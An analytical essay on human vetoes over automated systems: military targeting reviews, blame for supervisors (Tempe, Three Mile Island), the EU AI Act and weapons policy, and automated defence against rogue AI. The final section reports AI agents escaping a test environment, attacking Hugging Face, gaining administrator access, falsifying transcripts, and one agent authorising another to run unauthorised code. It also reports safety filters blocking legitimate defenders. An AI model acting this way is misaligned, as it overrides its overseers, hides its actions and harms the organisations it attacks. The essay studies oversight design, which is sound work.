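A veto rule might relieve one kind of pressure on officers, because stopping to think would no longer hold up the attack. But superiors who want more targets could shorten the countdown or send more names at once. Under a consent rule, an overloaded officer at least produces a backlog that superiors will notice.

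### Missing refusals

As with the Patriot shootdowns, we can't calculate what share of wrong targets reviewers caught in any of these cases, because the public doesn't know how many they rejected. Even the number of wrong strikes is uncertain. The monitoring group Airwars recorded about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran during the war, but found it hard to tell whether American or Israeli forces were responsible.

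Officers troubled by what they did are more likely to contact a journalist than officers who thought their reviews were careful, so the witnesses are not a random sample. Journalists also hear more about disasters and near misses than about targets that someone removed from a list. Nearly everyone involved has an interest in how these cases are explained. Armed forces want to show that people remain in charge, analysts may prefer to blame software, and supporters of military AI may prefer to blame analysts. The three senators who asked in September for inspectors general to examine the Minab and ship cases are Democrats scrutinising a Republican administration. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter relied on press reports and did not independently establish the failures.

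If even one officer authorised bombings after checking only that the target was male, then having a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a review of the evidence. But testimony of this kind can't show that most approvals were made this way, in Gaza or in the war with Iran.

Armed forces could test whether reviewers catch mistaken targets without disclosing real targets. They could plant known civilian sites among the proposals in an exercise and publish how many of them reviewers rejected.

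## Blame and the legal duties of nominal supervisors

An armed force that puts an officer at the end of a targeting process also has someone to blame when a strike goes wrong, whether or not the officer could have caught the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

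A supervisor with a useless veto is an obvious candidate for blame, because everyone else has a reason to ask why the supervisor didn't use it.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish developed the idea from two accidents. On 28 March 1979, workers clearing a blocked pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

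This was a false veto, since the operators stopped an automatic action that was correct. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects that attention to them obscured the roles of the designers who had left out the indicator and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe.

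In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The remedy was to push the nose down, but by then the angle was so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

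Elish points out that certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot is left to blame. A veto window could divide blame in the same way. A machine that announced its action and waited the required number of seconds would be counted as working correctly, and whatever followed would be the supervisor's failure. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for weapons might therefore protect manufacturers if courts considered five seconds enough.

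Two accidents can't show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish was writing about public perceptions in the United States rather than legal liability. The article also includes a counterexample from the mid-1980s, when a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. Operators are probably most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public and they were visibly in a position to intervene.

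### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the driver to brake instead. The driver was looking down towards her phone, and an account in her name had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the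 impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Herzberg was in plain view for at least 5.6 seconds, about twice the average time that drivers in simulators take to touch the controls. The safety driver therefore had more control than Elish's definition suggests. She had also broken a company rule against using phones.

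The company had also made such a lapse likely. Its self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. Managers said they spot-checked videos of drivers but couldn't document how often. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one, according to Fortune (2019). The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. She had never been reprimanded and had recently earned a performance award.

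Uber had also removed a technical safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

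The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk management among the contributing factors. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". Sterz and colleagues would go further, since they cite supervising self-driving vehicles as a job dull enough to defeat self-control. But boredom is a better excuse for losing focus than for watching a television show. The fairest reading is that the driver and the company were both at fault.

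In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Blaming her was reasonable, so the case supports Elish mainly because no one higher up was convicted.

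### A crew that nobody blamed

US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew were obvious candidates for a crumple zone, because they made the final decision and two allied airmen died. But they had followed their procedures, whereas Uber's driver had broken hers. A military investigating its own soldiers may also be more lenient than a county prosecutor.

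Clearing the crew didn't shift the blame to Patriot's designers or its operators' trainers. The American summary attributed the misidentification to a failed transponder on the British jet, while the British inquiry also criticised Patriot's classification criteria and the crew's training. Evidently, a technology can avoid blame even when no human is blamed in its place, leaving nobody accountable for the deaths.

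In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) offer a way to tell these cases apart. An operator who follows a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it shows weak automation bias, which they associate with negligence. An operator who knows of such evidence and follows the machine anyway shows strong automation bias, which they regard as giving up one's own judgement. If no contrary evidence was available, or the workload left no reasonable chance to check, the mistake is not a case of either kind of bias.

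On this test, Uber's driver was negligent because the evidence was visible through the windscreen, but the people who shot down the Tornado were not, because nearly everything on their screens supported firing. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. If the officers had no time to verify its targets, the wrongful deaths resulted from misuse of the system, not automation bias. That would make whoever set the pace responsible.

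The test works poorly for some of Manzey's students, who fit neither kind of bias because they consulted the right readings but weren't aware that these contradicted the aid. An investigator with only a log of clicks might well mistake them for people who had knowingly ignored the evidence.

### How people divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about fatal crashes in cars with two drivers, one in charge and the other able to intervene. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made a mistake, because the driver in charge was about to hit a pedestrian and the other failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

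A missed veto belongs to the second group, since the machine chooses a wrong action and the supervisor lets it through. The supervisor could then receive more than an equal share of the blame.

An experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues comes closer still to Elish's claim (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, 2022). Participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had left the driver less able to prevent the crash.

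Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for comparable mistakes. This is fairly easy to reconcile with Elish, because no human was sharing the driving to absorb the blame. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), by Peng Liu and Yong Du, is harder to reconcile. The human and the automation shared control of the car, and people judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than an equivalent one caused by the human.

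People may therefore be lenient towards machines only when both the human and the machine fail. If so, Elish's claim is too broad to describe how people see automation in general, but it fits missed vetoes well. However, all of these experiments asked people about imaginary crashes. A juror hears days of evidence about a real crash, and only about the defendants a prosecutor has chosen to charge.

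### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Lawmakers can decide in advance what a supervisor must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to use a stop button or a similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state.

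The article mentions automation bias by name but requires only that providers enable supervisors to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness helps somewhat, but the students whom Skitka taught about the bias still followed many of the wrong prompts. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch.

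Article 14 sets no minimum time either. A stop button that nobody can press in time hardly allows effective oversight, but regulators and courts would have to settle that. The strictest rule requires management by consent for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

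These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

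### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main rule for American weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for treaty talks in Geneva, the US government explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to switch on an automatic defence may already have exercised enough judgement. This reasoning is close to Wood's thermostat argument.

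The directive therefore doesn't require a veto, but it defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. That definition ties the veto window to the harm, which makes more sense than a fixed number of seconds, but it relies on the operator being able to tell when an engagement is wrong. The directive also requires a weapon to break off or get further input from an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended.

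The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, keeping the phrase about human judgement. Its terms are still disputed. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

### The treaty talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The group will also recommend whether it should be binding.

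The choice of verb took most of a night. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept "negotiate", and that by 3.30 a.m. a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had also disappeared. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but other reports describe the same outcome. In October, 163 countries had voted in a UN committee to move to negotiations, with only five against, but the convention works by consensus, so the majority couldn't prevail.

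The conference also endorsed principles that the experts had agreed in September, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Under these principles, countries should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit where and for how long they operate, and make it possible to deactivate them where feasible. Countries should also take measures against automation bias.

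The principles don't cover a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. They might therefore not cover a system in which an officer approves each target, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each. They would presumably cover a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it.

Under the principles, responsibility also cannot pass to machines. This stops a government from blaming the software, but it doesn't alone settle which person is responsible. A government could still blame an operator who had only ten seconds to press a stop button.

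### Oversight as a licence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them.

The second objection holds even when a supervisor does some good. Suppose one action in 500 is wrong and does 1,000 units of harm, while each correct action does 1 unit of good. Without a supervisor, the machine does about 1 unit of net harm per action on average. A supervisor who stops 14% of the wrong actions and 3% of the correct ones reduces this by about 0.25 units, to about 0.75. If a regulator approved the machine only because it had a supervisor, the supervisor's presence has made the public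 worse off.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

Defenders of oversight can reply that a named supervisor gives at least one person a reason to look for mistakes and the standing to object to them. Some evidence supports the first claim. In a simulator experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Standing also matters. The officer who kept the president's airborne command post on the ground in June 1980 had the standing to object, while the people who called for the USS Gettysburg to stop shooting did not.

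The reply is a good reason to appoint a supervisor for a machine already worth running. It doesn't answer Green's complaint about machines that are approved only because they have a supervisor. An agency could meet both concerns by deciding whether the machine would be acceptable if the supervisor caught no errors, and then appointing one anyway. Where the case for the machine depends on the supervisor, the agency should have to measure what share of errors the supervisor catches before approving the machine.

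### What a fair duty would require

An organisation that wants to hold supervisors responsible for missed errors should first show that the supervisors could have caught them. Supervisors need enough time for the checks the job requires, as tested with slower staff under a normal workload, and information other than the machine's own conclusion. If either is missing, the duty should fall on whoever designed the job. A court could apply this test to Uber's driver without excusing her, because she had seconds to act and a clear view of the road. It could then consider separately what the company owed to other road users.

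Authority means that a supervisor can stop or pause an action without first finding someone more senior, and that the rest of the organisation obeys. Article 26 comes close to requiring this, but it doesn't say that a supervisor may veto an action without risking their job.

That protection matters because even an ideal supervisor will often stop correct actions when a missed error does far more harm than a false veto. A manager who disciplines people for those vetoes teaches them not to veto. Petrov was reprimanded even though he was right.

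American aviation has a partial precedent. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could protect any veto made in good faith, while leaving supervisors answerable for ignoring the screen. Organisations would also have to ask supervisors to explain the actions they allow as routinely as the ones they stop, which they could do by picking a sample of the actions that went ahead.

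## Whether a veto makes automated defence against rogue AI safer

Suppose AI agents start breaking into an organisation's computers against the wishes of the people responsible for the agents. Defensive software can disconnect a server or suspend an agent in under a second, faster than anyone can think about it. But cutting off something harmless by mistake could shut down a hospital or a payment system, so the designers give a supervisor a veto window. A mistaken veto would leave a hostile agent running.

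### How fast the attackers were

In July 2026, the developer OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log, or one every ten seconds if spread evenly over a weekend.

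Nobody could have judged those actions one by one. But the defenders lost days, so a few seconds would have made little difference. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, but even if the alert had come several hours later, a person with the authority to stop the tests would have had time to do so. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the incident illustrates a need for defence at machine speed but doesn't establish a measured advantage for attackers or defenders.

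Some defences have to act too quickly for a human to veto them. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes software that checks the safety messages cars send each other every 100 milliseconds. Because regulations do not yet define what such software may do alone, early versions might have to wait for human confirmation before blocking anything, which would make them considerably less effective.

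For many defenders, a veto would mean less human control than they have now. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) found that every publicly disclosed government system it could locate leaves each defensive action to an analyst. *BlueSTAR* (2026) argues that leaving such decisions to analysts was sound only while attacks moved at human speed.

### The case for a weak veto

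Even a hurried supervisor could probably stop software that was about to disconnect every server in the building, because people are good at catching such obvious mistakes. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) goes further and calls human oversight essential. It points out that XBOW, a hacking tool advertised as needing no human input, had a security team check its findings before submitting them. But that team had no countdown, so the example is better evidence for human review than for a veto that must be used within seconds.

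A supervisor may also know something the software doesn't. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, imagine a defensive agent that sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server during a large, approved data migration, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. Anyone who knew about the migration could have recognised the mistake at a glance, much as Petrov recognised that five missiles made an odd first strike. But Kang and colleagues say the error occurred because the organisation hadn't given the software its migration schedule. Once the software has the schedule, the veto is useful only for facts that nobody has recorded yet.

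A human veto may also help because people and machines make different mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expects a human reviewer's errors to overlap less with an AI's than another AI's would, because people learn in different ways from different data. For example, images altered to fool AI classifiers affect people much less. But they do affect people who have very little time to look, so a short veto window may remove part of this advantage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. An AI trained on human supervision will tend to keep the errors its supervisors failed to notice, and later reviewers are likely to miss the same ones.

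Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. A result of 1 means that the reviewer and the machine fail independently, but a reviewer who misses everything also scores 1. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts missed nearly everything, so their score of 1.1 makes them look almost independent of the automated reviewer. The measure therefore means little without the reviewer's hit rate.

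Finally, software that offers a veto has to describe what it is about to do in terms a person can follow. Kang and colleagues want the display to show which systems the action affects, how uncertain the software is and whether anyone can undo the result. Engineers could use such descriptions to find faults during testing, even if no supervisor ever used the veto. This is a good argument for having software describe its actions in advance, but a designer can require that without relying on a veto.

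### The case against

Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, even with no countdown and no attack under way. A supervisor facing both would probably catch even fewer errors.

Wrong vetoes can also help the attacker. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves. Willison (2026) describes tests in which an automated reviewer stopped an AI agent from shutting down a harmful process. Software made both mistakes, but a supervisor with ten seconds to judge an unfamiliar command could easily make the same kind of mistake.

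A hostile agent might exploit the veto by flooding the supervisor with decoys, or by taking over the supervisor's account and cancelling the defence. A takeover is plausible, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. The veto therefore has to run on a system that the attacked network doesn't control.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that people may not notice when their own oversight fails. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 users of AI agents accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly, and recognised these lapses only in retrospect. An audit can give the same false assurance. Kang and colleagues propose recording the probability that a qualified person can override an action within a set time. This would expose a button that nobody can reach in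 time, but it doesn't measure whether people recognise mistakes. In their migration example, human oversight passes the audit even though the software wrongly isolated the server.

A veto could also displace better safeguards. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frequent approval requests lead users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to switch off its restrictions, as many Claude Code users have. This is less of a problem with a veto, because it doesn't hold up work while it waits for an answer. The greater danger is probably that managers count the veto as a safeguard and spend less on ways to undo mistakes, though none of these sources measures how often that happens.

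### Three seconds, thirty seconds and ten minutes

The earlier formula for the value of a veto treats waiting as free, but during an attack it isn't. Suppose disconnecting a compromised server prevents C units of damage, which would otherwise build up evenly over a time T. A veto window of length w then gives up the fraction w/T of that benefit, even if nobody vetoes anything. For windows no longer than T, the value of the veto per action becomes

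V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·C·[f + (1 − f)·w/T]

where p is again the share of actions that are wrong, L the harm a wrong action does, h the hit rate and f the false veto rate.

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of disconnections, a wrong disconnection does 200 units of harm, and a correct one prevents 100. Without a supervisor, the system prevents a net 85 units of harm per disconnection on average. The hit rates and false veto rates below are guesses. Three seconds is barely enough time to press a button. The 70% hit rate for ten minutes is generous, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most hidden defects and needed about ten minutes to fix the rest.

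| | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed hit rate | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Assumed false veto rate | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Value if the damage takes 10 minutes | −1.4 | −3.5 | −88 |
| Value if the damage takes 1 hour | −1.0 | +0.4 | −10.4 |
| Value if the damage takes 1 day | −0.9 | +1.1 | +4.5 |

On these assumptions, the three-second veto does more harm than good, however slow the attack. Against a slow attack, it would do more good than harm if the supervisor wrongly stopped fewer than about 1% of correct disconnections, or if more than about 9% of the system's disconnections were wrong. The first condition is plausible if supervisors are told to stop only glaring mistakes. But a software rule could catch many of those mistakes, for instance by refusing to disconnect any server on a protected list.

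The 30-second veto is worthwhile if the damage takes longer than about 40 minutes to build up, but somebody must already be watching the screen. Since the July attack, Hugging Face has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes", which is quick for a security team but too slow for a 30-second window.

The ten-minute veto is worthwhile only if the damage takes more than about three hours. Against a ten-minute attack, a defence with this veto is worse than no defence, because every correct disconnection comes too late while some wrong ones still go ahead.

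The calculation also assumes that the supervisor judges only one action. If the software had announced a separate suspension for each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, a supervisor with a ten-minute window would have had less than a second for each, and so would have had to make one decision about the whole group.

### Acting first

When an action is easy to undo, the software can act at once and give a person ten minutes to reverse it. This replaces the veto window with a review after the action, which uses the same person for the same ten minutes without delaying the defence. If the harm from a wrong disconnection builds up over a day, the review is worth about 5 units per action in the example, however fast the attack is.

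The advantage disappears when a wrong action causes immediate harm, as it might if a disconnected server ran the alarms in intensive care. Ghanem would let software isolate a working server without approval only if someone has tested a way to restore it automatically. Kang and colleagues would withdraw the software's authority to act whenever a practice reversal fails. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Knack and Burke call for explicit limits on which irreversible actions the software may take without authorisation.

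### Limits, plans and a power to halt

People can also make most of the decisions before an attack begins. Kang and colleagues propose that an organisation specify which systems the software may act on, when, around what kinds of data and with which responses. The software might be allowed to isolate an office laptop at any time during normal operation, need two people's approval to act on a customer-facing service, and only give advice during a migration. It could never cancel everyone's credentials at once. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that the limits commanders set can matter more than last-minute interventions, although it still considers operators an essential final safeguard.

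Limits let people think without a countdown, but someone has to keep them up to date. In the imaginary migration, the organisation had set limits but forgotten to include the migration. Limits can also be too tight to allow a response to an attack nobody expected. Kang and colleagues therefore allow temporary exceptions, though each one leaves some of the judgement to the software. For example, strong signs of ransomware can justify isolating a server that is normally off limits.

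Approving plans in advance has a similar strength, since users reject a far larger share of a coding agent's plans than of its individual commands. Security teams already write "playbooks", fixed sequences of responses to particular alarms, which they can examine for days and rehearse. But a sound playbook doesn't help analysts decide whether an alarm is real, which *BlueSTAR* identifies as one of the decisions they still make.

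Deciding whether to halt everything requires less detailed judgement. Since the July incident, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Staff who are still unsure by then are supposed to stop the agents, whereas under a veto the same uncertainty would let the agents continue. This rule suits research, where a pause usually wastes only time and computing power. But the agents keep running if nobody answers the alert, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

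Halting the suspected agents contains an attack, while halting the defensive software in effect vetoes every defensive action at once. An organisation needs to be able to do both, because its defensive software may malfunction or an attacker may take control of it. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt the defence, and want a halt to reduce its powers rather than open a new route for attackers. Ghanem adds that a halt from outside may be the only control that still works once an attacker has compromised the AI models that all the internal checks rely on.

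Reviewing an action afterwards can't save the first victim, but it can correct the limits before the next attack. With help from AI, Hugging Face completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. But the records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, so logs need to be stored where the agents can't alter them. METR's investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable themselves.

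The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends combining several of these methods instead of relying on a person to approve or reject each action. One of its examples is OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible when the concern is ordinary mistakes, but riskier with an agent that might behave well only until it has more freedom. The guidance doesn't cover agents that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as their engineers built them, which a defence against rogue AI would also have to handle.

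### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI could use a three-second window much better than a person could. Anthropic's automated reviewer, unlike the human testers, blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues built for Codex stopped the agent in 90% of artificial test cases where it overstepped its task. It also stopped 99% of attempts at the main kinds of attack that hide instructions in what an agent reads. In real use it approved about 99% of requests, so it rarely stopped the agent.

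Those rates come from tests that the developers chose, and Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer is not a protection against scheming. It checks only actions that need extra permission, and an agent that hides its intentions may make a harmful request look harmless. Another AI's approval can also be worthless. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

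The more general problem is shared errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI systems triaged 82,332 test cases, and each was wrong in about 19 or 20% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. When one system was wrong, the other was also wrong about 70% of the time.

Buying the second AI from another company may not be enough, because developers train on much of the same public data. Ghanem recommends measuring the overlap again after every change of model, and using conventional software checks where possible, since they don't share a language model's tendencies. Persuasive text can't change the result of a program that looks up the migration schedule, although the program will miss a migration that nobody entered.

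Sending a human supervisor only the cases on which the two AIs disagree would leave few enough to allow minutes for each. But in *Harnessing Disagreement*, the two AIs agreed on 91% of the cases in which the combined system dangerously underestimated a threat. The supervisor would never see such cases without also reviewing a random sample of those on which the AIs agreed.
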